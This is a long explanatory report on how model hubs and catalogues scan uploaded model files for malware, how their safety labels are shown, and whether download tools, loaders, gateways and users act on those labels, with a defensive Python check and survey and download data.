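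For a safetensors file, the hub calculates a hash and checks that the file's structure matches its format. For a pickle file, it also runs a ClamAV scan and a test load with restricted functions. Even if a pickle file passes, it stays blocked until someone has reviewed it in isolation.

The rule currently causes almost no disruption at Arc en Ciel. The site lists 16,064 downloadable model versions, of which 15,976 are in safetensors and none are pickles, and it reports no blocked files. The same rule would be more disruptive at Hugging Face, which hosts many older pickles.

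Arc en Ciel reports these figures itself. They include one model version that exists only on an outside site. The hub is supposed to block such files until it has checked a local copy, yet it lists all 16,064 versions as clean on the same page. This may be a bookkeeping error, but an outside audit would be better evidence than the hub's own figures that the block works.

### Microsoft's catalogue

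Microsoft Foundry is a cloud service for building and running AI applications. Customers choose models from its catalogue and run them on Microsoft's servers. In 2024 Microsoft announced that it was using a scanner from the security company HiddenLayer to check open models before adding them to the curated part of the catalogue. The announcement, which HiddenLayer's Dang co-wrote, lists checks for malicious code, security vulnerabilities, backdoors and signs of tampering. If the scanner has checked a model, the model's description page shows HiddenLayer's verification.

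The scan didn't cover models that customers imported directly from Hugging Face or had trained further themselves, or proprietary models such as OpenAI's. In March 2025 Microsoft described the same four checks in nearly the same words, but said it ran them on its "highest-visibility models". For DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model then getting a lot of attention, experts also examined the source code and tried to attack the system. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) still describes the malware scan as a service for high-visibility models.

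That leaves customers to work out what it means when any other model hasn't been scanned. In *When Open-Sourced models in Azure AI Foundry model catalog*, a post on Microsoft's question forum, Ng (2025) asked whether a widely used text-matching model was safe to use, given that the catalogue showed it as not scanned. The display evidently confused Ng even though Ng worked at Microsoft.

Two months later, Microsoft (2025) announced that Hugging Face had scanned all the models in the catalogue's Hugging Face collection "to be safe". If Hugging Face had already done this by March, it had scanned the model in Ng's question, but the catalogue showed only that Microsoft had not.

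The process for this collection has since become more detailed. The two companies pick popular models, check their licences and inspect each repository for code that would run on loading (Hugging Face, 2026). They then copy the weights to Microsoft's storage and test the model on the hardware it will use. The article names no malware scanner for the weights, but the collection accepts only safetensors files, which rules out pickle attacks. It isn't clear how strictly this rule applies, because the article also lists a supported program for running GGUF models.

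Popularity alone would be a poor safeguard, as the fake Privacy Filter showed. The inspection for executable code is more useful against that kind of attack. If a model needs outside Python code to load, the companies either fix it or leave it out, though they may allow exceptions after a thorough review.

Microsoft doesn't explain in its announcements what happens to a model that fails the malware scan. Presumably it could keep the model out of the catalogue. That would be much easier than blocking a file on an open hub, because no customer's program depends on a model that Microsoft hasn't listed yet, and a person can check for a false alarm before it is listed. But customers have fewer models to choose from, since the Hugging Face collection offers thousands of models, a small fraction of those on the hub.

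Microsoft's *AI model security (Preview)* describes a scanner for customers' own models, which they upload to Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's service for training and managing models. Customers have to turn the scanner on. It runs once a week and can't scan files over 10 GB. It reports its findings as security recommendations, with a severity rating and advice on what to do, but the documentation doesn't mention automatic blocking. A malicious file could therefore be in use for days before its first scan, unless developers also run the scanner when they build or release their software.

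### What happens to the label when someone copies a model?

A hub stores a file's label on its website, not in the file. Suppose Hugging Face has labelled the image classifier's `pytorch_model.bin` "unsafe", and a user downloads it and uploads it to ModelScope. Unless ModelScope runs a scan that it doesn't document, nobody checks the identical copy, and its page has no warning.

Hubs also copy models in bulk. In 2024, OpenCSG added a feature that lets it mirror thousands of repositories from other sites. Siddiq and colleagues counted 1,013 new repositories with custom code on OpenCSG in June 2024 and 3,863 in August, and they attribute the August peak partly to this feature. Those two months account for about four-fifths of the custom-code repositories they found on OpenCSG. Most of the hub's riskier repositories may therefore be copies, and the hub has no documented scan.

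A takedown on one hub doesn't remove copies on other hubs either. A copy of timdedid's model stayed on Ollama after the takedown on Hugging Face. We can't tell from this whether Ollama scans uploads, because Hugging Face does scan them and its scanners hadn't flagged the file.

Clean scan results can also lose information when another hub reports them. Microsoft said that Hugging Face had scanned the whole collection, but didn't say which file versions were scanned or with which scanners. Microsoft now copies the weights once and serves them from its own storage, so a warning that Hugging Face adds later wouldn't automatically appear beside Microsoft's copy. Microsoft says it continues to monitor its main models for changes that affect their trustworthiness, but doesn't say how.

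The most reliable remedy is for the recipient to scan the copy again. Arc en Ciel's policy requires this for files from other sites. Organisations can do the same on their own servers. The British intelligence agency GCHQ develops a model store called Bailo, which automatically scans uploads if its administrator has set up the scanners. The default scanners are ClamAV and ModelScan, according to GCHQ's *Scanning Files*.

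A second option is to look up the original scan result. A private model store can do this if it fetches models from Hugging Face itself, because it knows where each file came from. Cloudsmith's *Extend EPM policies to HuggingFace artifacts* explains that models a customer uploads by hand lack the hub's information about their publisher. The store would also have trouble finding the right scan result for these models, unless it could search by hash.

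Someone who has a model file from elsewhere can send its hash to Civitai and get back the matching model's record, including the scan results. A program can check up to 100 files in one request. A search for a single file returns the same "not found" error whether Civitai has no match or has unpublished the model, so a user can't tell an unknown file from one that Civitai has withdrawn, possibly because it was harmful.

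Hash lookups also fail if someone has converted the model to another format or compressed its weights, which people often do to run models on ordinary computers.

NVIDIA signs models before it publishes them in its NGC catalogue. The digital signature can be copied along with the model, and users can check it with NVIDIA's public certificate before they run the model. A valid signature shows that the files came from NVIDIA and that nobody has changed them since. It can't replace a scan, because it doesn't show that the files are harmless. An attacker could also sign a malicious model, though not as NVIDIA.

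### The hubs side by side

The rows for ModelScope, OpenCSG, PyTorch Hub, OpenMMLab and Kaggle describe 2025, and these hubs may have added scans or warnings since.

| Hub or catalogue | Automatic scan | Scanner | What users see | Effect of a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Yes | ClamAV, picklescan and outside companies' scanners | File labels and repository warnings | Download stays available |
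| ModelScope | None documented | None documented | Warning about custom code, after download | Not applicable |
| OpenCSG | None documented | None documented | No documented warning | Not applicable |
| PyTorch Hub | None documented | None documented | Request to confirm trust in a repository | Not applicable |
| OpenMMLab | None documented | Maintainers review the code | No documented warning | Maintainers can refuse a contribution |
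| Kaggle Models | None documented | None documented | No documented warning | Not applicable |
| Civitai | Yes | Probably ClamAV, and a pickle scanner | Separate results in each file's record | Not documented |
| Arc en Ciel | Yes | Format checks; also ClamAV for pickles | Scan status | Download blocked |
| Microsoft Foundry, prominent models | Yes, before listing | HiddenLayer's, as of 2024 | Note on the model's page | Not documented |
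| Microsoft Foundry, Hugging Face collection | Inspection for custom code, before listing | Not named | Only models that passed | Model fixed or left out |
| Azure Machine Learning, customers' own models | Weekly, if turned on | Microsoft Defender for Cloud | Security recommendations | No documented block |

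## Do download tools and loading libraries act on the label?

Hugging Face's download tools don't use the label by default, and neither do the loaders that open the files. A program can download a file that the hub has marked "unsafe" and load it without warning the user. Users who want to enforce the label have to write the check themselves or rely on an organisation's download gateway. The loaders have other protections, which depend on a file's format and contents.

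### One call to `from_pretrained`

Suppose the researcher has packaged the image classifier for Transformers. The stranger can now download and load it with one line:

`model = AutoModelForImageClassification.from_pretrained("researcher/image-classifier")`

The function first chooses a weights file by its format. According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, it takes safetensors weights if the repository has them, so it would skip a pickle beside a safetensors file even if the pickle were labeled "safe". If the repository has only a pickle, the function takes it even if it is labeled "unsafe". The guide says that the hub scans every repository for malware, and it still warns users to be careful with custom code, but it describes no setting for checking the scan results.

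Next, the client library huggingface_hub downloads the file. Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub._snapshot_download*, from a release that apparently predates version 1.0, contains the steps for downloading a whole repository:

1. The library sends the hub the repository's name and the version it wants. If the caller didn't give a version, it uses the main branch, which normally means the newest commit.
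2. The hub returns the commit's code and a list of file names.
3. The library drops any files that the caller has excluded by name.
4. It downloads the remaining files from that commit.

The request in step 1 leaves out the option that would add scan results, so the library has no label to show or enforce. Newer releases probably work the same way, since callers still have to request scan results separately according to Hugging Face's April 2026 documentation, *HfApi Client*. It also describes a "dry run", which previews a download by listing each file's name, size, commit and location on disk, and whether the computer already has a copy. The preview doesn't include the files' labels.

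The library caches downloaded files in a folder named after the commit. If the stranger's program needs the same commit again, it can use the cached copy. This step doesn't check whether the hub has changed the file's label since the first download.

With the older release, a program could also keep loading a malicious model from its cache after Hugging Face had disabled the repository, with no error to alert the user. When the hub returns an error for a repository, the library uses the cached copy of the requested version if there is one. The code does this for private and missing repositories, and would probably do it for disabled ones too.

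The last step is the loader, which receives only the location of a file on disk and so never sees the label.

### Requesting scan results from the hub

People who download models without visiting the website have noticed the gap. In a forum thread, *Is there any way to get model scan results*, a user of Hugging Face's command-line program asked how to get the results before downloading a malicious file. The reply pointed to `expand`, a parameter for programmers. It is one of two ways to request scan results in Hugging Face's Python library:

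| Function | Setting | Field with the result | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| `model_info` | `securityStatus=True` | `security_repo_status` | The repository |
| `get_paths_info` | `expand=True` | `security` | Each file that the caller names |
| `list_repo_tree` | `expand=True` | `security` | Each file in a folder |

Both settings are off by default. With `expand`, the hub returns 50 results at a time instead of 1,000, because looking up the extra details takes its servers more work. That extra work may be one reason ordinary downloads don't include labels. The burden on a single user is small, since even the language model BLOOM, whose weights are split into 72 files, would take only a few requests.

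The `security` field includes `av_scan`, which holds the antivirus result, `pickle_import_scan`, which holds the import scan's result, and `safe`, which is either true or false. According to Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.hf_api*, from the same older release, the library sets `safe` to true only if the hub's status for the file is exactly "safe". Any other status, including any added later, makes it false. That release kept no separate results from Guardian, JFrog or VirusTotal, so a program could detect that a file was flagged but not which outside company had flagged it.

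### A check before downloading

A careful user could run a short program like this sketch, which assumes that the classifier's weights are in a pickle:

```python
from huggingface_hub import HfApi, snapshot_download

repo = "researcher/image-classifier"
wanted = ["config.json", "pytorch_model.bin"]
pickles = ["pytorch_model.bin"]

api = HfApi()
commit = api.model_info(repo).sha
found = api.get_paths_info(repo, wanted, expand=True, revision=commit)
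scans = {item.path: item.security for item in found}

for name in wanted:
    scan = scans.get(name)
    if scan is None or not scan["safe"]:
        raise SystemExit(f"{name}: flagged, unexamined or missing")
    if name in pickles and scan["pickle_import_scan"] is None:
        raise SystemExit(f"{name}: no import scan")

folder = snapshot_download(repo, revision=commit, allow_patterns=wanted,
                           local_dir=f"classifier-{commit}")
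```

The program first gets the hash of the newest commit and stores it in `commit`. It then requests scan results for the two files in that commit. If either file is missing, flagged or without a result, the program stops before downloading anything. It must check for missing files because `get_paths_info` silently skips names it can't find.

The extra test for pickles guards against a "safe" label on a file that the import scan never read. In Hugging Face's example scan result, a settings file has `None` for its import scan. The documentation doesn't list the field's other possible values, so the user should first print the result for a few known pickles and adjust the test if the hub reports a missing scan differently.

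If both files pass, the program downloads them from the same commit into a new folder. The ordinary cache would be less suitable, because its folder for that commit might already contain unchecked files from an earlier download, such as weights. Reusing a folder with a fixed name would also be risky, because if the older release of the library can't reach the hub, it returns the existing folder with only a warning, and that folder could hold a different version.

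The stranger can then pass `folder` to `from_pretrained` instead of the repository's name, so the function reads the checked files from disk.

This check will refuse many harmless pickles. If the files' overall status matched Qin and colleagues' import-scan results, the program would refuse 3,704 of their 9,544 pickles (39%), including the 706 that they inspected and found harmless. Refusing only "unsafe" files would stop just 21, but would let through every file that no scanner had read.

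For most users the best response to a refusal is to look for a safetensors version of the model. If the newest commit is only a few minutes old, they could also wait for the scans to finish or use an earlier commit that passes.

The check also can't correct a wrong label, so it would have accepted the two Skops exploits that the hub marked "safe". It doesn't cover anything a file downloads later, such as the second model in the attack JFrog described.

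### Why the commit has to match

Suppose the program had requested labels for the main branch and then downloaded it without storing the commit. At 10:00 the newest commit is harmless, and the program sees that its files are labelled "safe". At 10:01 the owner uploads a new commit with a malicious pickle under the same name. At 10:02 the program downloads the main branch and gets the malicious file, which the hub may not have scanned yet. The label it checked was for the earlier file.

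An attacker doesn't need such exact timing, because many people check a model once, when they choose it, and then let their programs fetch the newest version for months. A check on the day of Mir2k's first upload, for example, would have missed the instruction the account added later.

A commit hash always identifies the same contents, whereas a branch or tag is a name that the owner can point to a different commit. A commit's labels can still change when a scanner improves, so someone who uses the same commit for a long time should check them again occasionally.

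LocalAI, an open-source program for running models on one's own computer, checks the hub's scan results before a download unless the user turns the check off. In one version of its code, the program refuses to download a repository if the hub reports an unsafe file. However, it doesn't request the results for a particular commit, and it ignores the part of the hub's response that indicates whether the scans have finished, so a repository uploaded a minute earlier could pass before its scans are complete.

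The commercial service described in Palo Alto Networks' *Scan a Hugging Face Model* checks the latest version of a repository unless the customer specifies a commit. If the repository changes after the scan, a customer who downloads the latest version may get files that the service has not checked.

### Protections that don't need a label

The preference for safetensors protects users even if every scanner fails, because an attack hidden in a pickle never runs when `from_pretrained` loads the safetensors file beside it instead. A repository warning can therefore concern a file that the function would never open. A tool that enforced labels should check the files it is about to load, not refuse a whole repository because of an old pickle.

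But safetensors is only a preference, and an attacker can publish a repository without it, as many honest owners do. For a strict rule, a user can download only files whose names end in `.safetensors` and `.json`, so that loading fails if the repository has only a pickle. Risks remain from the Python files that some models need and from any bugs in the program that reads the weights.

#### Restricted loading in PyTorch

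To protect people who still need pickle, PyTorch's `torch.load` function has a `weights_only` setting that replaces the normal pickle interpreter with a restricted one. The PyTorch announcement *BC-Breaking Change* explains that the restricted interpreter doesn't import modules or functions named in the file. It calls only listed functions that PyTorch needs to rebuild ordinary weights. If it loaded the "hello world" pickle, it would stop at `os.system` with an error.

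Unlike an import scan, this check happens while the file is loading. The loader itself applies the rule, so there can be no mismatch between where a scanner looks for the pickle in an archive and where the loader finds it. The check also works on files that have never been on a hub. The announcement cites an attack by a ByteDance intern who put malicious code into saved models to disrupt training on a large group of computers. Those files were presumably internal, so no hub would have labelled them.

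The restriction also rejects harmless files. A file that holds a plain table of weights should load as before, but one that holds a complete PyTorch model object fails unless the user sets `weights_only=False`. Some other objects, such as arrays from the numerical library NumPy, load only after the user adds the necessary functions or classes to the permitted list. Adding one known class is much safer than turning the restriction off, because an unrestricted file can call any function.

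The hub may rate a pickle "caution" because of an unfamiliar import. If the file loads with restricted loading on and nothing added to the list of allowed functions, the unfamiliar function never ran, and the user has less reason to worry about the label.

The protection also depends on the version of PyTorch. According to onnxruntime's *Use weights_only for torch.load checkpoints*, a change to Microsoft's software for running models, the `weights_only` setting was off by default up to PyTorch 2.5 and has been on since 2.6. The same `torch.load` call can therefore run a malicious pickle in version 2.5 and refuse it in 2.6. The onnxruntime developers explicitly requested restricted loading in two of their programs to address this.

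Transformers needed a similar repair. When someone resumes an interrupted training run, the library reloads the saved state of its random-number generator. One function did this without setting `weights_only`. It used a different safeguard, a temporary list of permitted functions, which had no effect on PyTorch versions before 2.6. *Fix unsafe torch.load() in _load_rng_state allowing arbitrary code execution* added the missing setting. The other `torch.load` calls in the same file already had it, so a reviewer could easily have assumed this one did too.

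#### Permission to run a repository's code

Transformers keeps `trust_remote_code` off by default, which stops users from accidentally running a repository's Python files when loading what looks like an ordinary model.

Once the setting is on, it allows all of the repository's code to run, without checking the scan label. That code can do more than build a model, as happened in the fake Qwen2 campaign.

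Hugging Face advises people who load custom code to specify a commit. That protects them if the owner, or an attacker who takes over the owner's account, later adds malicious code. It doesn't help if the commit they chose already contains malicious code, so somebody still has to read the code first.

Settings like these also work only if the library applies them correctly. In 2026, diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generation models, had security flaws that could weaken its protection against untrusted code. Users therefore need to keep their libraries up to date even if they never change the default settings.

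### Gateways that refuse files

A company can enforce a rule for all its staff with a download gateway. Hugging Face's client library makes this fairly easy because its `endpoint` setting determines which server it contacts, and the company can change that setting from Hugging Face's address to the gateway's. When a developer calls `from_pretrained`, the request goes to the gateway, which checks the file against the company's rules and either delivers it or returns an error. The developer's program needs no code for handling labels.

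Developers can change the address back, so a gateway works reliably only if the company also blocks direct connections to the hub. The scanner may still need a direct connection. Palo Alto Networks tells customers to allow access to Hugging Face's domain before they scan a model there. A company could give that access only to the scanning server.

JFrog sells a gateway called Curation, which checks requested packages and models against a customer's policies. Cloudsmith's gateway uses a simpler rule to enforce the hub's own label, rejecting any model without a "SAFE" result from Hugging Face.

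According to JFrog's *Scan Your ML Models*, a data scientist can also run `jf malicious-scan` on a model already on their own disk before loading it. The scan examines the exact copy that the loader will open, in time to prevent harm. But the user has to remember to run the command, which isn't necessary with a gateway.

The paid version of Guardian leaves more of the enforcement to the customer. It comes as a library for the customer's own programs and as a command-line tool. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Scanning Models*, customers who use the library are responsible for allowing or blocking a model after they receive the result. The command-line tool returns an error code if it finds the model unsafe. An automated build can stop on that code, but a program that ignores it will still load the model.

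Customers can also set rules that don't depend on finding malicious code. Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Security Rules* lists checks on a model's licence, format and location, and on whether it comes from an organisation that Hugging Face has verified. For example, a rule that accepts only safetensors files could block a malicious pickle file that every scanner had missed. The rules can't be applied to private Hugging Face repositories, because the service can't scan them, and one scan can include at most 1,000 files.

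MalHug was an early example of scanning inside a company. Researchers built the system and ran it with Ant Group, a Chinese financial-technology company, on Ant's internal copy of Hugging Face. Over about three months it monitored more than 705,000 models and found the 91 malicious ones that Digregorio and colleagues cite, along with nine malicious dataset-loading scripts. An internal copy is a good place to block files because the company controls what it serves. But the published results concern detection, so they don't show how often blocking would have interrupted legitimate work.

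### What happens when the scanner is wrong?

When downloads go through a gateway, a false alarm stops the download instead of just adding a warning. A program that worked yesterday may fail today because the scanner's definitions changed.

The company then needs someone who can grant an exception quickly. Each exception should cover one file, identified by its hash, because an exception for the model's name or owner would also admit later versions. If exceptions take a week, developers will probably look for a way around the gateway, perhaps by copying the file from a computer at home, which would leave the company with neither the label nor a record of the download.

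A company needs a separate rule for files whose scans don't complete. Admitting them all would help attackers, but refusing them all would let a fault in the scanning service stop work across the company. A reasonable compromise is to refuse new files but keep serving stored copies that have already passed a scan. The company would have to check with its supplier that this is possible, and test it with a file that the scanner can't read.

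Gateways also let through malicious files that their scanners don't recognise. They often use the same companies' scanners as the hub, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. A gateway that relied on the hub's JFrog and Protect AI scans would have let through the most popular fake Qwen2 model.

The gateway does help once someone has discovered the mistake. Palo Alto Networks has a rule that blocks a chosen model whatever the other checks find, so a customer can act on a news report without waiting for the scanner to improve. If the gateway keeps a log, the customer can also see who downloaded the model before the block and have them delete their cached copies.

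## Do people heed the warnings?

Nobody seems to know whether people heed the warnings. No published experiment has tested how people react to a warning on a model page, and Hugging Face hasn't released data on what visitors do after seeing one. Indirect evidence shows that people keep using many flagged models, but it also suggests that most "unsafe" flags on pickle files are false alarms, so using a flagged model is often reasonable.

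### What would count as evidence?

To heed a warning, a person has to see it, understand it and change what they do because of it. The stranger clearly heeds the warning if they see that the hub has labelled the image classifier's pickle "unsafe" and download a safetensors version instead. It should also count if they read the scan report, work out that the flagged import is harmless and then download the pickle, because the warning led them to check. But in the download statistics, they would then look the same as someone who never noticed the label.

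Hugging Face could use its own records to measure the effect of its warnings, comparing a repository's downloads before and after a scan flagged it with those of similar unflagged repositories to allow for ordinary ups and downs. For a stronger test, it could show randomly chosen visitors different versions of the warning on files that a person has already confirmed to be harmless, then count how many visitors opened the scan report, downloaded the file or left.

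Either test would have to separate people who visit the page from programs that download files without opening the page. People who download models from the command line, like the user who started the thread *Is there any way to get model scan results*, may want to heed warnings but never see them.

Other forum posts show that some people notice warnings. The student with the recommender system worried about losing an account, and CIRCL wanted to correct what it thought was a false alarm. But people who post about a warning have already seen it, so their posts can't show how many others missed it.

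### Popular files with bad labels

In their sample of 8,859 recent, popular files, Qin and colleagues also recorded the number of downloads for the most popular pickle file in each import-scan category.

| Import-scan result | Files | Publisher of the most popular one | Its monthly downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5,840 | OpenAI | 7.2 million |
| Caution | 2,998 | NVIDIA | 1.5 million |
| Unsafe | 21 | BoltzGen | 0.6 million |

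An "unsafe" result evidently doesn't stop a model from being popular, but the 600,000 downloads don't mean 600,000 people ignored a warning. One program can download a model many times, for instance whenever a company starts a new server. Some people may have chosen the model before the scan flagged it, and others may have followed a tutorial that never mentions the hub's page.

A warning could deter many readers and still barely change total downloads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that programs already in use account for 590,000 of the monthly downloads and people who have just read the page account for the other 10,000. If the warning deterred half of these readers, downloads would fall to 595,000, a drop of less than 1%.

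Users who went ahead despite the warnings also seem to have been right. Qin and colleagues listed each pickle's instructions with Python's `pickletools` module, read them, and found nothing malicious in any of the 21 "unsafe" files. In a BoltzGen file, for example, scanners had flagged a standard summing function from a library that measures how well models perform.

Reading the listing gives good evidence about what happens when a pickle loads, because the listing includes the functions the pickle calls and their arguments. It can't rule out a backdoor in the network or harmful Python code elsewhere in the repository.

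Downloads of confirmed malware don't show whether people heed warnings either, because the known scan results in those cases contained no warning.

### Flagged models in other people's code

A reference to a model in a program is better evidence of use than a download, because somebody chose to put it there. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched public code on GitHub for the exact names of 16,977 models that Protect AI's Insights DB had flagged by January 2026.

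Of the flagged models, 3,757 (22.1%) appeared in at least one project. Their names appeared 21,313 times across 5,040 code repositories. Flagged models also appeared in 1,239 Spaces on the hub, and 419 other models were built from them.

The model with the most references is one that Hugging Face made for software tests. The second most referenced model classifies text as positive or negative, and 449 code repositories mention it. Insights DB flags this model because its pickle could run code, but that doesn't mean the pickle contains an attack. Other developers had trained 24 new models from it, and only four of those had moved to safetensors.

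These counts show that a public flag doesn't keep a model out of other people's software. They don't show how often developers ignore flags, for three reasons:

- Developers who saw a flag and chose another model left no reference for the researchers to find.
- Some developers may have written their code before Insights DB flagged the model. The totals don't separate these cases.
- There is no comparison with unflagged models of similar age and popularity. If 30% of those appeared on GitHub, the flags might be putting people off, but if the figure were 22%, the flags would seem to make no difference.

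Nguyen and colleagues also examined how programs use the flagged models, searching 1,156 non-test Python files for recurring patterns in the code around each model's name. None of the patterns included a step to check where the model came from or whether its file was safe. Where the code did check a condition before loading, it did so for a practical purpose, such as finding out whether the computer already had a copy.

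This suggests that few developers turn a warning into an automatic check. However, the researchers could have missed rare kinds of checks because their method looks for common patterns. Manual checks, such as reading the scan report before writing the program, would leave no trace in the code.

The researchers then looked for places in the programs' code that load the models in a way that could trigger the flagged problem. They found 553, of which 533 involved pickle or similar formats. In 261 of those 533, the developer had left out or turned off an available protection.

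The real exposure is probably smaller, because the count includes calls to `from_pretrained` and `torch.load` without an explicit protective setting. Developers may have relied on the defaults, which prefer safetensors and, in current versions of PyTorch, restrict pickle loading.

In 48 places, developers had set `trust_remote_code=True`, which allowed a flagged model's Python code to run. Their choice is easier to recognise as deliberate, but the setting doesn't show whether they had seen the flag or read the code first.

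### What practitioners say about scanners and "safe" settings

Digregorio and colleagues surveyed people they recruited through social media and by contacting professionals in universities and companies. They didn't mention that the survey was about security, to avoid prompting participants to worry about it. Of the 62 people who completed it, the results cover only the 53 who had loaded or shared machine-learning models. Nine of those 53 worked mainly in cybersecurity.

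The researchers asked 53 participants whether they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub such as Hugging Face, which has built-in scanners, and 39 (74%) said they would. The researchers describe their findings as indicative because the sample is small, and people who answer a survey on social media may differ from other practitioners. The question also didn't separate the scanners from the hub, so some participants may have said yes only because they trusted a familiar name.

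The result concerns how scanning reassures people, not how they respond to a warning. If scanners make people more relaxed about every file on a hub, people may take less care with files that no scanner could read, such as the two Skops exploits that Hugging Face labelled "safe".

The survey also showed participants four short programs that load a model, two for Keras and two for PyTorch. The programs in each pair differed mainly in whether a protective setting was on. Participants rated their comfort from 1 to 10 and gave reasons for any discomfort.

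| Program | Average comfort | Participants worried about harmful code, of 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, `safe_mode=False` | 4.5 | 44 |
| Keras, `safe_mode=True` | 7.8 | 8 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=False` | 5.9 | 28 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=True` | 7.0 | 13 |

Both increases in comfort are larger than chance would easily explain, and the one for Keras is much larger. The word "safe" may be part of the reason, because `safe_mode=False` reads like a warning while `weights_only=False` sounds like a technical detail. Either library can run code hidden in a model file when the protection is off, but many more people worried about the Keras program.

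The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the names. Participants were told that the protected PyTorch program needed a separate definition of the model, possibly from someone else's code, and Digregorio and colleagues point out that this could have worried them too. An experiment that changed only the name of one setting would show whether the name itself makes a difference.

The protection in Keras didn't justify such confidence. The same researchers found several ways to run code despite safe mode, and Keras has since fixed them. With older `.h5` files, the library had silently ignored the safe mode setting. When the researchers reported this, Google's security team replied that safe mode wasn't reliable enough to be a security boundary and was perhaps poorly named.

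A hub's "safe" label could mislead people in the same way, although the survey didn't test labels. It also didn't test what people do after seeing a warning, and those who report feeling uneasy about a program may still run it when they have a deadline.

### How believable is an "unsafe" label?

Whether people should heed a warning depends on how often such warnings are right. JFrog counted more than 96% of the "unsafe" flags from pickle scanning as false alarms, which suggests that the warnings are rarely right. But the company had an interest in a high figure and didn't publish a list of the models, so others can't check its count.

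Taken at face value, the figure means that if a person sees such a flag and knows nothing else about the model, there is at most a 4% chance that the file is malicious.

The results from Qin and colleagues are compatible with this. If 4% of "unsafe" flags were right, 21 independent flags would all be wrong about 42% of the time (0.96²¹), so a sample of 21 is too small to distinguish a rate of 4% from zero. The files also weren't independent, since most belonged to the same family of models, and they all came from popular repositories.

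#### Two ways to count false alarms

The 96% is a share of flags. Qin and colleagues measured a different quantity, the share of harmless files that a scanner flags. In their smaller test, Picklescan flagged about a quarter of the harmless files. Their larger test had 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. Of those it could scan, Picklescan flagged 28.7% of the harmless files and all the malicious ones.

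These rates are compatible with JFrog's figure because the share of flags that are wrong depends heavily on how rare malicious files are. In the larger test, about 9% of the files were malicious, and the published scores imply that about 24% of picklescan's flags were right. On a hub, where malicious files are much rarer, a much smaller share of its flags would be right. The tests also seem to include picklescan's milder warnings about unfamiliar imports, whereas JFrog counted only "unsafe" flags.

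Most of a scanner's warnings can be false even if it flags few harmless files. In the sample of 8,859 files, the hub wrongly rated 0.24% "unsafe". Suppose a hub has 10,000 harmless pickles and one malicious pickle, which the scanner catches. At that rate, the scanner would also flag about 24 harmless files, so 24 of its 25 warnings, or 96%, would be false. The single malicious file is an assumption to keep the arithmetic simple, not an estimate for Hugging Face.

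#### What one flag should mean to a user

In this example, the flag is usually wrong but still very informative, because it raises the user's estimated risk from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 25, a 400-fold increase. Many people would accept the first risk without a thought, but few should accept a 1 in 25 chance that a stranger will get their passwords when they could avoid it in a few minutes.

If each flag has a 4% chance of being right, a person who ignores ten of them has about a two-thirds chance (0.96¹⁰) of never encountering a malicious file. Most people who ignore flags will therefore see nothing bad happen, and may conclude that the warnings are worthless.

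The average also covers very different models. JFrog counted models, not visits to their pages. False alarms on popular models reach many people, while a malicious upload may have few visitors, so a flag that someone sees is probably right less than 4% of the time. But a flag on an unknown account's week-old repository deserves more attention than one on a YOLO model that thousands of people have used for a year.

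Fortunately, the user can often avoid the question by choosing a safetensors version or using PyTorch's restricted loading.

#### "Suspicious" and "caution"

Milder warnings are far more common. In its discussion of Lambda layers, JFrog mentioned more than 28,000 "suspicious" models, one of which was a legitimate model with 3 million monthly downloads. The company argued that so many warnings teach people to ignore the label, which is plausible, but it offered no data on users to support this.

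The import scan's "caution" could have a similar effect. The sample from Qin and colleagues had 143 "caution" files for every "unsafe" one, so someone who regularly uses pickles will often see "caution" but almost never "unsafe". The hub makes this worse by labelling each file with its most severe verdict.

### What happens when developers have to respond?

A label requires no response, so it leaves little evidence of what people thought of it. Researchers have studied two other security measures that do require developers to make a decision. The studies show how developers treat security when it interferes with their work, though neither measure is a scan warning.

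The first is the `trust_remote_code` setting. Siddiq and colleagues collected about 600 online discussions of this setting and its equivalent in PyTorch Hub. Most came from GitHub, where developers report problems and propose changes to software. The researchers read each discussion and sorted the concerns by theme.

Some developers understood the danger and refused to turn the setting on. Others copied the repository and edited its files to avoid needing the setting, which gave them more control but also more code to maintain. Many wanted the main library's maintainers to add the model's code to the library, so that nobody would have to trust a stranger's version.

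Other developers misunderstood what they were agreeing to. Some thought the setting only allowed the library to read a model's description, and some confused it with choosing a particular version of the repository. Developers also complained about errors that didn't explain the problem, and about programs that failed because one part of the software didn't pass the setting on to another. A developer who runs into such an error may turn the setting on just to make it go away.

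Siddiq and colleagues searched for discussions using the names of the settings, so their collection can't show what developers think about scan labels. It also overrepresents developers who had problems, because people rarely post about a setting that works. The two researchers who selected the discussions agreed only moderately on which ones were relevant, and a senior colleague settled the disagreements. The themes are therefore more useful as a list of possible reactions than as a measure of how common each one is.

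The second measure is how model owners respond to Hugging Face's conversion tool, which offers them a safetensors copy of their model. Casey and colleagues found that owners had accepted 13.9% of these offers by 2024 and left 83.5% open. The tool had already done most of the conversion work, so effort alone can't explain the low acceptance rate.

Lack of trust may partly explain this. The researchers found only 27 proposals with at least two comments from people, and a main concern in those was whether the converted model would still work properly. Some owners reported files that wouldn't load or models that performed worse. One commenter cared more about safetensors files loading faster than about security. Many owners who didn't respond may have stopped maintaining their models, especially since anyone could request a conversion of someone else's public repository.

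Owners accepted 30.6% of the proposals in 2024, up from 12.7% in 2023. The rate was 93% where Hugging Face's own staff were involved, so people who knew the tool and the reason for it nearly always accepted. These figures are two years old and don't cover people who download models.

### Lessons from browser warnings

Researchers have tested security warnings much more thoroughly in web browsers than on model hubs. For *You've Been Warned* (2008), Egelman, Cranor and Hong ran a laboratory experiment with 60 people. The researchers sent participants phishing emails, which imitate a real company to steal passwords, and observed what happened when participants followed the links.

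Some participants saw an active warning, which interrupted them and made them choose what to do. Others saw a passive one, which appeared beside the page without blocking it. Of those who saw an active warning, 79% heeded it, while only one participant heeded the passive warning. The experiment was small and used browsers that are now long out of date, but the difference is very large.

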